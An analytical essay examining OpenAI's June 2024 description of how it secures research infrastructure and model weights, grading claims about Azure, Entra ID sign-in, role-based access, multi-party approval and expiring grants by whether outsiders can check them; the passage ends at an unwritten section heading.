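# OpenAI's June 2024 account of how it secures its research infrastructure

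## What OpenAI published and how to test its claims

On 5 June 2024, OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a short description of how it protects the clusters of thousands of linked computers on which it trains its models. It covers how staff sign in, who approves access to sensitive files, how the company separates programs from one another and from the Internet, and who tests the defences. McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, called it "a rare glimpse" of such arrangements.

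OpenAI has since used the post as evidence. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published in February before an AI summit in Paris, reports on the voluntary commitments the company made at earlier summits. The report mentions "significant investments" in protecting unreleased models and links to the June post for the architecture. So although the post looks like an engineering blog entry, its wording matters to anyone checking whether OpenAI kept its promises.

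### Model weights and why they are hard to protect

OpenAI's research environment is the clusters, storage and networks where it trains and tests models, as distinct from the systems that serve customers. The most valuable things in it are model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A training program adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's output, then saves them. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, an earlier OpenAI post from 3 May 2024, describes weights as sequences of numbers stored in one or more files that embody the algorithms, data and computing power used to produce them.

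Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it on suitable hardware and software without repeating the training, which is the expensive part. The copy is identical to the original, which stays in place, so no missing file reveals the theft. OpenAI also loses control of the copy. When customers use a model through OpenAI's own service, the company can watch for misuse, add safeguards or close an account. In the model card for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights it released on purpose, OpenAI warns that once the weights are out, determined attackers could train away the model's refusals, and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. A thief would have the same freedom with a model whose weights OpenAI had decided to keep private.

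*Exfiltration* is the copying of protected data out of an environment without permission. The person who does it may be an outsider who has broken in or an *insider*, meaning an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access to some internal systems. An outsider who hijacks an employee's account falls between the two, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate user.

The obvious remedy would be to lock the files away, and OpenAI gives examples of how other industries do this with their most valuable secrets. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, can keep their master keys permanently offline and split a key into pieces so that several people must come together to use it. Cryptocurrency owners can do something similar with offline wallets. Some keys that must stay online can be stored in special chips, though those chips perform only a limited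 range of operations.

Weights are hard to protect in these ways because they are in constant use. A server must have them loaded to answer a customer's question, and researchers need them on the training clusters to develop the next model. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and anyone who controls the computer at that moment can in principle take them.

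OpenAI's 2021 engineering post *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* suggests how many places can hold a model's weights. Large training jobs regularly saved their state so that they could resume after a machine failed. Most jobs read data or these saved states from cloud storage, or kept them on a machine's local disk. Each saved state includes the weights at that point, so one training run leaves a series of partly and fully trained copies, which researchers have good reasons to open.

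### What the June post contains

OpenAI says the post is meant to help other AI laboratories and security professionals secure their own systems. In the same sentence, it adds in parentheses that it is hiring, and it ends the post by inviting readers to apply for open roles or a grant. Because OpenAI wrote the post partly to attract security engineers, readers should expect it to emphasize interesting technology and not to list weak spots.

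OpenAI follows its introduction with a threat model, a statement of what is being protected, from whom, and against what kind of harm. It ranks unreleased model weights first among its assets because they are "core intellectual property", and also lists algorithmic secrets (the unpublished methods behind its models) and other sensitive material. It wants to protect these assets from exfiltration and compromise. OpenAI also says researchers need enough access to be productive, and almost every control in the post is a compromise between security and that need.

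The threat model gives little detail about who the attackers might be. A month earlier OpenAI had written of "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims", a phrase that suggests states. In the June threat model it names no attacker, and it mentions unauthorised internal access and the takeover of employees' accounts only later, in passing. The stated reason for protecting the weights is commercial. The threat model does not cover the harm someone could do with a stolen model, although the same controls would help prevent that too.

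OpenAI next describes the architecture in six parts: identity, the Kubernetes software that runs the programs, storage of passwords and similar secrets, access for researchers and developers, the pipelines that change the infrastructure, and a short passage on flexibility. It then lists four measures for protecting weights, followed by sections on audits and testing, future research, and job openings. The section on weights is one of the shorter ones, although OpenAI ranks them as its most important asset. Most of the detail about how the controls work is in the architecture section.

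OpenAI calls the details in the post "high-level", which excuses it from giving settings and numbers. It also calls the post a "current snapshot" of features that will evolve, so every claim in it is about June 2024. If OpenAI dropped a control in 2025, the post would still have been accurate, and a reader in December 2026 can't infer from its present tense that the controls it describes are still in place.

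### The earlier post about the future

The post of 3 May 2024 is easy to confuse with the one of 5 June. The company published them about a month apart, the titles resemble each other, and OpenAI links from the second back to the first. In May, however, OpenAI was mostly proposing things. It set out six measures which, it wrote, would still require research, investment and commitment:

- Trusted computing for AI accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that train and run models. The chips would prove cryptographically that they are genuine, and weights would stay encrypted until they reached a chip with permission to decrypt them.
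- Isolation of networks and tenants. Sensitive systems could work cut off from the Internet, and neither another customer of the same cloud company nor that company's own engineers could reach the weights.
- Better physical and operational security in data centres, from bans on carrying storage devices in or out to remote "kill switches" that isolate a site or wipe its data.
- Audit and compliance programmes written for AI.
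- Use of AI in cyber defence.
- Resilience, redundancy and research, on the assumption that any single control will fail.

The first of these would have solved much of the problem of decrypted weights if it had been in place, because someone who broke into the storage or the host computer would find only encrypted files. OpenAI acknowledged that the technology was not ready. Early versions for GPUs were only just reaching the market, and the equivalent technology on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities. OpenAI said success was "far from given".

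The June post, by contrast, mostly describes controls that OpenAI had in operation. However, in May the company also reported that it already used its models to analyse security data, and in June it was still only "exploring" compliance regimes for the research environment. The distinction still matters because someone who merges the two texts will credit OpenAI with hardware encryption of its weights, which the June post does not claim.

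### A test for each claim

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI can inspect the research environment. What an outsider can do is take each sentence and ask what would count against it. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. What mechanism has OpenAI named? There is none in the statement that "we prioritize the security of these systems". A rule that blocks outgoing traffic to any address not on a list is a mechanism.
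2. How much does it cover? It might apply to the entire research environment, to part of it, or only to resources that OpenAI classes as "sensitive".
3. Has OpenAI given a value, such as the number of people who must approve a request or the number of days before a permission lapses?
4. Which record would show the claim false, and who can see that record?

OpenAI says that access to storage containing model weights requires approval by more than one person. This statement names a mechanism, and it fairly clearly covers storage in the research environment that holds weights. It doesn't specify the number of approvers, since "multi-party" could mean two people or five. OpenAI's access service presumably logs who approved what. Someone who compared that log with the list of accounts able to open the storage could disprove the claim by finding an account approved by fewer than two people. OpenAI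 holds both records, and an auditor could ask for them, but a member of the public could not.

The answer to the fourth question determines a claim's grade. A claim is *checkable from outside* if people with no special relationship to OpenAI can see a record that could show it false, such as a supplier's annual report, a court filing or a public account of an outage. It is *checkable only with access* if such a record exists, or would have to exist for the control to work, but is held by OpenAI, its cloud providers, an auditor or an authority with the power to demand it. The approval rule is in this group. A claim is *not checkable as written* if no record could contradict it. One example is OpenAI's remark that it is "at the forefront" of developing new security controls, because the company has not said what would count as being at the forefront.

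These grades measure how useful a sentence is to a reader, and a poor grade is not evidence that the company lied. A company has decent reasons to keep some values secret. For example, an intruder who knows that two approvals open the storage also knows how many accounts to hijack. Still, a reader who cannot see a value should not assume a reassuring one. Many sentences in the post also contain several claims, which can receive different grades.

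### What the qualifiers do

The most important words in the post are probably "may include". OpenAI introduces its measures for protecting model weights with "These measures may include", then lists authorisation, access, egress controls (egress is network traffic leaving an environment) and detection. Read literally, the sentence would be true even if OpenAI had none of the four in place, so a record showing that one of them did not exist would not contradict it.

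On a charitable reading, a lawyer or a cautious editor added the phrase, and it means something like "for example". The list supports this reading, since OpenAI wrote the items as flat statements in the present tense. Three of the four claims also appear elsewhere in the post without the qualifier. In the architecture section, OpenAI states that access to weight storage needs multi-party approval, that it refuses outgoing traffic by default, and that it has internal detection tools. Because these statements don't depend on the qualifier, they are the ones to grade.

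The fourth is different because OpenAI makes the specific claim only under "may include". There it writes that the storage for research weights connects to its environment by private link, meaning a connection over the cloud provider's own network and not the public Internet. In the nearest unqualified sentence, OpenAI writes only that it uses such links extensively "where offered", without mentioning weights.

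Other qualifiers narrow a claim without making it meaningless. OpenAI applies an extra layer of isolation to "some higher-risk tasks", a phrase that doesn't specify which tasks or who chooses them. The statement that access policies "can be defined to be stringent or flexible" describes what the software permits and gives little information about how OpenAI has configured it. OpenAI also decides what counts as "sensitive", a word it uses throughout. If it reclassified a storage account as not sensitive, the rules for sensitive resources would stop applying to that account, but every sentence about those rules would still be true.

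OpenAI qualifies all its claims in the passage on flexibility, where it writes that it is sometimes vital to allow exceptions, with "appropriate compensating controls". These are substitute safeguards for cases where the normal rule does not apply. Any large organisation has exceptions, and it is to OpenAI's credit that it admits this, but they make its claims harder to test. If an auditor found a cluster with unrestricted access to the Internet, OpenAI could reply that this was an approved exception. The auditor would then also need the list of exceptions and their substitute safeguards before calling the original claim false.

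### Azure and Kubernetes

OpenAI's claim that its research architecture is "built on Azure, utilizing Kubernetes for orchestration" does well on the test. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Kubernetes is software that schedules and manages programs, packaged in containers, across many machines. Both are named products, which answers the first question, and the claim hardly needs a value. Its coverage is less clear, because "our technical architecture for research" could mean every research machine or only the usual arrangement.

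OpenAI's claim that its research infrastructure runs on Azure can be checked against statements by Microsoft, which bills OpenAI for the service. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), which covers the financial year to the end of June 2024 and therefore the date of the post, states that Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and powered all of its workloads. Microsoft is not a neutral source, because it is a major investor in OpenAI and gains from advertising the connection. But it had direct knowledge, and a listed company faces more serious consequences for a false statement in an annual report than for one in a blog post. The statement also agrees with OpenAI's announcement eighteen months earlier that it trained all its models on Azure supercomputers and that Azure would remain the exclusive provider for research as well as products (OpenAI, 2023).

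An announcement that OpenAI was training models on another company's cloud would have counted against the claim. On 11 June 2024, six days after the post, Oracle (2024) announced something close to that. It would supply OpenAI with additional capacity by extending Microsoft's Azure AI platform onto Oracle's own cloud. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle Cloud*, OpenAI then clarified that it would use the Oracle machines for inference (running finished models) and "other needs", while all pre-training of its frontier models, the first and largest stage of training, would stay on supercomputers built with Microsoft. This is consistent with the claim, although "other needs" could include some research. The episode also shows that a system described as running on Azure may be in a building that another company owns, with technicians that company employs, and this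 may matter more for physical security than which platform the system runs on.

According to a case study by the Kubernetes project, OpenAI began running Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud in 2016 and moved to Azure in early 2017, while keeping some machines in its own data centres. By January 2021 OpenAI had a research cluster of 7,500 machines running Kubernetes, with networking specific to Azure, and named GPT-3 among the models the infrastructure supported. More recently, Jorge Palma, who leads product management for Microsoft's Kubernetes service, said in Techzine's *How Microsoft scales Azure Kubernetes Service for OpenAI* that OpenAI's clusters on that service had grown to 50,000 and even 75,000 machines.

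Another piece of evidence comes from an outage on 11 December 2024, when a faulty update took down ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for several hours. In its public explanation, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), OpenAI disclosed that it ran hundreds of Kubernetes clusters around the world and that the update had overwhelmed the part of Kubernetes that administers them. Incident reports like this are valuable because they aren't written to impress. But this one mostly concerns the systems that serve customers, so it adds little about research.

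Outside evidence doesn't establish how much of OpenAI's research infrastructure runs on Kubernetes. This matters because several of the security controls in the June 2024 post are Kubernetes features that protect only what runs inside it, and the post doesn't say that all workloads do. *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) reported that OpenAI used Kubernetes for most of its experiments, while its largest workloads managed cloud virtual machines directly. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully said "We use Kubernetes" in 2018 even though its biggest training jobs, presumably the ones with the most valuable weights, ran outside it. The 2021 post suggests that OpenAI later brought large models under Kubernetes too.

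Outsiders can confirm from the public record that OpenAI built its research systems on Azure and used Kubernetes to run them. Only someone with access could check whether every training job in June 2024 ran under Kubernetes, using an inventory of machines that OpenAI and Microsoft could produce. Neither check would show whether OpenAI had configured the two products well, and many companies have suffered break-ins on reputable clouds.

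### How the snapshot has aged

The Azure claim was accurate in June 2024 but is now out of date. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity, keeping only a right of first refusal, and approved OpenAI's plans to build more of its own capacity, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025). In October 2025 OpenAI announced that Microsoft no longer had the right of first refusal. By April 2026 OpenAI was calling Microsoft its "primary" cloud partner.

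OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*, an engineering post from May 2026, lists the large machines on which the company trains frontier models, including a site with Oracle in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. The post describes actual use, which contracts alone cannot establish. A job advertisement that OpenAI had online in June 2026 also suggests that it keeps model weights in more than one cloud. *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that protects "model weights, customer data, and critical systems across multiple cloud environments". The advertisement alone would be weak evidence, since the several clouds might hold only customer data, but the Abilene site makes that unlikely.

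OpenAI's 2024 post described its sign-in system, storage permissions and private links in terms of Azure services. On another company's cloud, each of those needs an equivalent or a bridge back to Azure, and a reader cannot learn from the post whether OpenAI has built one. Some of the architecture has lasted. The 2026 advertisement still mentions Access Manager, the internal service through which staff request access. Other parts are changing. In 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI wrote that it was raising the security standards for the environments in which it trains and evaluates models, at great cost and with delays to its research.

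## Signing in and being given a role

A researcher at OpenAI who wants to open a saved copy of an unreleased model must first prove who she is (authentication). A system then decides whether she may open that file (authorisation). In June 2024, OpenAI used Microsoft's Entra ID for authentication and AccessManager, a service it had built itself, for much of the authorisation.

### Logging in

Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, stores an organisation's accounts and handles sign-in. After checking the researcher's credentials, it issues *tokens*, small pieces of signed data that her programs present in place of a password. According to Microsoft, an access token works only for one combination of user, program and resource, and by default lasts 60 to 90 minutes. When it expires, her program gets a new one in the background with a refresh token, which stays valid until someone revokes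 it or it goes unused for 90 days. She could go months without entering her credentials again, unless OpenAI requires her to sign in more often.

This convenience makes tokens worth stealing, because a thief who copies one may need neither the password nor the second login step. For this reason, the UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy*, guidance for the department's software teams, does not allow tokens to be extended beyond one hour. If someone stole an eight-hour token, the department could not end the session until the token expired. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation cancels tokens almost immediately when an administrator disables an account or a password changes, but only where both the program and the resource support it. OpenAI's post does not give token lifetimes or mention this feature.

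OpenAI also does not specify which login methods it requires. The choice matters because a fake login page can capture a password and a code from a phone and pass both to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key resists this attack because it responds only to the real site's address. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later told SecurityBrief that the company had made YubiKeys, a brand of hardware key, "a standard part" of how it protects employees. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI used the keys internally before offering them to ChatGPT users.

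Both articles covered a commercial partnership with the maker of the keys, and "standard" is weaker than "mandatory". If staff who lose a key can log in with a code from a phone instead, an attacker will target the code. Checking whether keys are compulsory would require access to Entra ID, where an auditor could export the login methods accepted for each group of staff. OpenAI did not claim in 2024 that keys were compulsory.

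### Suspicious logins

OpenAI writes that Entra ID "enables risk-based verification on session creation" and the detection of anomalous logins. Microsoft defines sign-in risk as the probability that a login attempt does not come from the owner of the account. The signals include an anonymising network, an unfamiliar device, or two logins from places the user is unlikely to have travelled between in the time available. When the estimated risk is high, Entra ID can require further proof of identity or refuse the login. The researcher could normally log in from her usual laptop in San Francisco without an extra check, while someone using her password from an anonymising network abroad might face one.

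Microsoft publishes a list of these detections, and it shows where they are weak:

- Entra ID runs only some of them during the login. It calculates others, including the one for atypical travel, offline, when the attacker's session may already be open.
- For new users, Microsoft switches off the check for unfamiliar devices and locations for at least five days while the system learns their habits.
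- The detector for anomalous tokens, which is the one meant to catch token theft, produces more false alarms than most.
- There is an alert for mass access to sensitive files, which sounds ideal for model weights. However, it covers SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's services for office documents, and OpenAI describes keeping its research weights in Azure storage accounts.

Login checks also do little against an insider who signs in as herself, from her own desk, and then misuses her access, so any control that catches her has to work after login.

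Anyone can confirm from Microsoft's documentation that Entra ID has these features, but because the claim says "enables", it would be true even of a customer that had never switched them on. Administrators have to configure the policies that act on a risk score, according to the Microsoft text collected by Entra Diff, and full details of most detections require one of the more expensive licences. Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether it blocked risky logins. They would need an export of its sign-in policies, including any accounts exempt from them, and logs of the logins that the policies refused.

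### Requesting a role

Signing in does not by itself give the researcher permission to open the file. Under the principle of *least privilege*, OpenAI should give each person or program only the permissions its task needs. The usual tool is role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions, such as "can read project A's storage", to a role and then assign people to that role. OpenAI should avoid broad *standing privilege*, which is permission that someone holds all the time, whether or not she is using it. Such permissions accumulate because a researcher who changes projects needs new ones immediately but loses nothing by keeping the old ones.

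From OpenAI's description, a request for something sensitive goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher searches for the resource in AccessManager.
2. GPT-4 suggests roles that would give her access to it.
3. She requests one of them.
4. AccessManager sends the request to the approvers whom the policy names. For storage that contains model weights, more than one person has to approve.
5. If they approve, she receives a time-limited grant, a permission that lapses after a set period.
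6. When the period ends she loses the access, unless she has renewed it.

OpenAI says that in step 4 the service "federates" decisions, meaning it spreads them among approvers instead of sending them all to one security desk. The approvers are probably people close to the resource, who know who is working on a project and can spot an odd request, though they may also be colleagues under the same deadline. The value of the step depends on the policies, and a policy that let any member of a large team approve any other member's request would fit OpenAI's description.

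Only someone with access to the policies and the approval log could check the routing claim, by looking for a grant approved by a person the policies don't list. OpenAI adds that authorised personnel make these decisions "with appropriate oversight", which can't be checked as written because the company doesn't say what counts as appropriate.

Roles also can't be narrower than the permissions the underlying systems offer. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices describe a single repository that held most of the company's code, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains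 no model weights. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub, the service that hosts the code, grants permission to read a whole repository, not individual folders inside it. Even with a careful approval process for that permission, AccessManager could still give a researcher far more access than she needs.

This is consistent with OpenAI's claims about model weights, but it is evidence that "least-privilege" doesn't describe the whole company. The exception matters because code is an obvious place to look for algorithmic secrets.

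### When GPT-4 suggests the wrong role

A large organisation can have far more roles than anyone remembers, so people ask for a broad one they know will work. OpenAI added GPT-4 to AccessManager to address this problem. If the software can find a narrower role that gives access to the same resource, the researcher has less reason to ask for the broad one.

As OpenAI describes it, GPT-4's suggestion of a role doesn't grant access by itself. If the suggested role doesn't give a researcher access to the file she needs, she will find out when she tries to use it and will have to ask again. She may keep a permission she doesn't need, but she will know about the mistake.

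A role that is too broad is worse than one that is too narrow, because the researcher has no reason to complain. For example, she might need to read one project's test results, and GPT-4 might suggest a role that can read and delete the results of every project. OpenAI relies on people to catch this at the initial request and again during multi-party approval, "if the policy for the specified role requires it". Otherwise, only the first check remains, and OpenAI does not specify who performs it. It could be a separate reviewer or the researcher herself, who would be judging an unfamiliar role by its name.

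OpenAI states its multi-party approval rule for sensitive *resources*, but its passage on GPT-4 ties approval to the policy for the *role*. This may leave a gap, because the two are equivalent only if every role that can open weight storage has a strict policy. Suppose an engineer created a broad role with a lenient policy, and someone later put model weights in storage that the role can read. GPT-4 might correctly report that the role opens the storage, and the request could then go through without a second approver.

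To rule this out, an auditor would need a list of every role, everything it gives access to and the approval it requires. OpenAI may not have had such a list in a convenient form. In 2026 it advertised for an identity engineering manager whose job would include building an "access graph and resource catalog" to make access decisions explainable. This suggests the mapping was incomplete two years after the June 2024 post, though OpenAI may have been seeking someone to rebuild a catalog it already had.

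OpenAI gives no results for the GPT-4 feature that suggests roles. An internal study could compare the permissions people held with those they used, before and after the change, and count how often approvers rejected a suggested role. Only someone with access to OpenAI's internal data could check the claim that the feature reduces dependence on broad roles, and only if OpenAI kept the earlier figures. The fair comparison is with staff choosing roles unaided, and a model that is sometimes wrong could still choose better than they do.

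### What an expiry date buys

OpenAI writes that access grants for sensitive resources expire "after a specified period of time", but does not say how long that is.

In a hypothetical case, 40 people each need to use a protected storage account once in a 90-day quarter, on dates spread evenly through it. Each person receives a 30-day grant when the need arises and does not renew it. On an average day, 40 × 30 ÷ 90, or about 13, of their user accounts can open the storage.

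| Length of grant | Accounts with access on an average day | Chance that one hijacked account, picked at random, has access that day | Grants to approve if all 40 need access all quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permanent | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 30 days | about 13 | 33% | 120 |
| 7 days | about 3 | 8% | 520 |

Expiring access helps most against an attacker who hijacks an account and has to act quickly. With 7-day grants, the hijacked account usually can't open the storage. The attacker can request access, but an approver then sees the request and may ask the real researcher about it. Expiry also removes old access from people who change teams, without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

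Expiring access hinders a patient attacker much less. If he can stay inside one account for the whole quarter, he will have access at some point under any of the three arrangements, and a week is probably long enough to copy a set of files. Expiry hinders an insider with a genuine need for the weights even less, because he can copy them on the first day of the grant.

The averages also depend on people needing access at different times. If all 40 need the storage in the week before a model launch, all 40 will have it that week even with 7-day grants. If everyone renews out of habit, the number stays at 40 while the approvers handle 520 grants a quarter, which makes them likely to start approving requests without reading them. A shorter period is therefore not always safer, and the right one depends on how people work.

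An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's real arrangement is closer to the bottom row of the table or the top, because even a five-year grant would fit the sentence in the post. Only an auditor with internal access can check the claim that grants expire, by exporting all current grants with their start and expiry dates. One grant to a sensitive resource with no expiry date would contradict the claim, unless OpenAI had approved an exception. The auditor should also export the permissions directly from Azure, because an administrator may have assigned some there without going through AccessManager, and the first export would miss them.

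OpenAI concludes that these controls "reduce the risk of unauthorized internal access and employee account compromise". It gives no measure of the reduction, so readers cannot check the claim as written. The claim is also slightly inaccurate, because an expiry date limits what someone can do after hijacking an employee's account but does not make the account harder to hijack.

Later statements suggest that OpenAI still had plenty of permanent access to remove. OpenAI's 2026 job advertisement includes a duty to "replace broad standing privilege" with access that depends on the level of risk. In August of that year, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a reconfiguration partly meant to reduce standing privileges. These statements don't show that the 2024 claim was false, because it covered only sensitive resources, but they do show that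 the research environment did not run entirely on temporary grants of access.

The advertisement also says OpenAI wanted to change the 2024 arrangement by having AccessManager grant routine access automatically, which could remove the human check on ordinary requests, and handle AI agents as well as people. An agent would receive time-limited permission for particular actions and would not share anyone else's credentials. These were goals for a manager not yet hired, so they are weak evidence about what was running in 2026.

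### Depending on Microsoft for identity

All of this assumes that whoever signs in as the researcher is the researcher. In September 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Entra ID, CVE-2025-55241, that undermined this assumption for its customers generally. Microsoft's advisory, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity score, and credits Dirk-jan Mollema of Outsider Security with reporting it. According to Hive Pro's *CVE-2025-55241*, an attacker could have impersonated any user in any customer's directory, including the most powerful administrators. The flaw bypassed multi-factor authentication and left few traces in the logs.

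Mollema found the flaw in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it for everyone before publishing the advisory on 4 September, without customers having to install anything. Microsoft recorded the flaw as not exploited, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it against OpenAI, but this is less reassuring than usual because the logs are sparse. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) still advised organisations to review their logs for suspicious activity "where available".

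Several of OpenAI's controls could fail together if the approvers in AccessManager also prove their identity through Entra ID. An attacker who can impersonate anyone could then submit a request as the researcher and approve it as her colleagues, and the approval log would look normal. OpenAI says Entra ID works alongside "internal authentication and authorization frameworks". These frameworks or the network controls around the storage might have stopped such an attack, but the post has too little detail to tell.

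The flaw doesn't mean OpenAI should run its own sign-in system. Microsoft watches for attacks across all its customers, so it can recognise a campaign that would look like a few stray logins to any one of them, and it could repair this flaw centrally. OpenAI's own identity software has had serious flaws too. Plumb reports that in 2026 outside security researchers used one to take over an employee's account and reach the company's internal code repository, and that OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they reported it.

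OpenAI says its identity system is built on Entra ID, but only someone with access to the sign-in configuration of each research system can check this. It would be more useful to check whether approving access to model weights requires proof of identity that does not depend on Entra ID, such as a signature from a separate hardware key. The same configuration could show this.

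## Approval by more than one person

An employee could gain access to model weights by requesting permission to read the storage that holds them, or by changing the settings that determine who has permission. In June 2024 OpenAI said that both routes require *multi-party approval*. The rule covers requests for sensitive resources, such as weight storage, and merging code into the *deployment branch*, the official copy of the code from which OpenAI sets up its research machines.

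Requiring colleagues' approval only for access to the storage would achieve little, because an engineer who was refused could rewrite the access rules instead. Google reasons the same way about its users' data. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, Google's description of the checks on software in its data centres, says the aim is to stop employees acting alone from reaching that data "directly or indirectly" without authorisation and a justification.

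### From request to record

OpenAI has published little about what happens between a request and its approval. Google's engineers describe their own process at length, and explain what makes such a process work, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in the 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*.

The researcher first submits a request that names what she wants to open and gives a reason. If the reason is free text, it can be as vague as "needed for work". Google prefers a structured justification, such as the number of a bug report or a customer's case, which software can check against the data requested. For model weights, the justification could be the number of an approved experiment, and the system could reject a request for a model that the experiment doesn't use.

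Someone else then reviews the request. The reviewer has to know the work well enough to notice something odd, so it is usually a teammate or a manager. The reviewer also has to be willing to refuse, and Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to turn down a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They consider the system "of little value" if people can't say no, and suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

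Software should count the approvals and then grant the permissions itself, because an administrator who can add permissions by hand can also add them when nobody has approved the request.

The system records who made each request, who approved it, when and why. Investigators can use these records to review past decisions, provided that the company keeps the records permanently and protects them from tampering. That protection needs to cover the log's own administrators, who could otherwise change the evidence of what they did.

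The process catches honest mistakes and makes attacks harder. Someone who has hijacked one account must hijack another or write a request that fools a real reviewer. However, Barrett and colleagues point out that everyone involved often uses the same centrally managed computers, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. For certain very risky operations, they recommend an extra signed confirmation from the requester's phone, which runs on a different platform. This confirms only that the requester meant to make the request, so a second person is still needed to guard against a dishonest requester.

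### What "multi-party" leaves open

Several quite different arrangements would fit OpenAI's wording:

- Does the requester count as a party? Common usage suggests that she might. Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, in *Deploying Code*, another chapter of the same book, class code review as a form of multi-party authorisation, even when the only parties are the author and one reviewer.
- How many people must approve? The minimum is one if the requester counts and two if she doesn't. OpenAI could also require more, or vary the number by model.
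- May the approvers be her teammates or subordinates? Nothing in OpenAI's description rules out a policy that lets a manager's own staff approve the manager's requests.
- Who writes the policy? OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform*, the 2026 job advertisement, describes a single team that builds the systems governing access across research, engineering and internal platforms. If one member of that team could edit a policy alone, she could name herself as the approver.
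- Can an administrator or executive bypass the rule? An administrator may have the technical means, for example by assigning a permission directly in Azure. An executive may have the authority to tell her to do it.

Only someone with access to OpenAI's log of grants can check the claim about weight storage. A grant with a single approver contradicts the claim only if the requester doesn't count as a party. If she does, an auditor would have to find a grant that she approved herself. The auditor should therefore get OpenAI's definition of "party" in writing before opening the log.

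Google is more precise about its own production services. It says that access requires a business justification and approval from another authorised individual. OpenAI could probably publish as much detail without giving an intruder much help.

By 2026, OpenAI had still not published the details of its approval rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples of the access controls on unreleased weights. This is slightly better evidence than the June post, because OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with Californian and European rules and introduces the list with "includes" rather than "may include". But the framework's security section doesn't give the number of approvers or any rule on bypassing them.

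### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer approves 10% of bad requests. If a request needs two approvals and the reviewers judge it independently, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of bad requests pass.

Now suppose that the second reviewer can see the first one's decision and copies it 80% of the time. She judges for herself in the other 20% of cases, and is wrong in a tenth of those. She therefore approves 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.10) = 82% of the bad requests that the first reviewer let through. The share of all bad requests that pass is 0.10 × 0.82, or 8.2%. That is only slightly below the 10% that pass with a single reviewer, for twice the reviewing work.

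| Reviewers | Bad requests that pass | Chance that at least one of five bad requests passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 10% | 41% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 5% |
| Two, the second copying 80% of the time | 8.2% | 35% |
| Three, the second and third each copying 80% of the time | 6.7% | 29% |

The number of approvers, which is the detail a reader would most like OpenAI to publish, may matter less than whether they decide independently. Three reviewers who copy each other's decisions are much worse than two who don't. A company can encourage independent decisions by hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided, or by choosing one reviewer from another team.

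The last column applies only if reviewers judge each attempt without regard to earlier ones and a refusal has no consequences, so an attacker can keep asking. If every refusal of a request for weights alerted the security team, the attacker might get only one or two attempts, which would help about as much as a better reviewer.

OpenAI could measure how often its approval process fails by having testers submit requests that should be rejected and counting how many are approved. It has not published such a test.

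The arithmetic also doesn't cover a request from an insider who needs a model's weights for her work but intends to steal them. Reviewers would be right to approve her request by any standard available to them. A second reviewer can check whether she has a reason for access but has no good way to check what she plans to do with it.

### One approval, many uses

In its list of measures for protecting weights, OpenAI writes that "access grants" to the storage accounts require multi-party approvals. As worded, this requires approval when access is granted, not each time someone uses it. A researcher with a grant may therefore be able to open the files alone, whenever she likes, until the grant expires.

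Barrett and colleagues say that companies often apply multi-party authorisation to something broad, such as joining a group with access to many resources. They recommend approving narrower actions where possible, because the approver then has a much better idea of what she is agreeing to. For model weights, "read access to this storage account" is a broad permission, while "copy this saved state of this model to that cluster" would be a narrow one. A tool would do the copying so that the researcher never handles the file herself.

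Requiring approval for every use would be impractical in a research environment where people and programs open saved states all day. The approvers would either hold up the work or stop reading the requests. A compromise would be to let training jobs read weights freely inside the cluster and require a second person's approval only when somebody wants to move a whole model out of it. Barrett and colleagues also describe a heavily monitored intermediary machine for cases where the underlying system can't offer narrow permissions. This machine can limit how fast someone works, log more of what they do and require a colleague's approval for each command.

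When someone approves a narrow action, the log records that action, but the approval log for a broad grant shows only who could have copied the weights, not who did. Recording that a person opened an interactive session, in which they type commands directly into a machine, adds little. Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of the tools that capture such sessions. An investigator therefore needs logs from the storage itself, and in August 2026 OpenAI was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs.

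The 2024 post gives good reason to think that, under OpenAI's rules, an employee couldn't give herself permission to read the weights. It doesn't show that copying them required more than one person.

### Reviewing changes to the infrastructure

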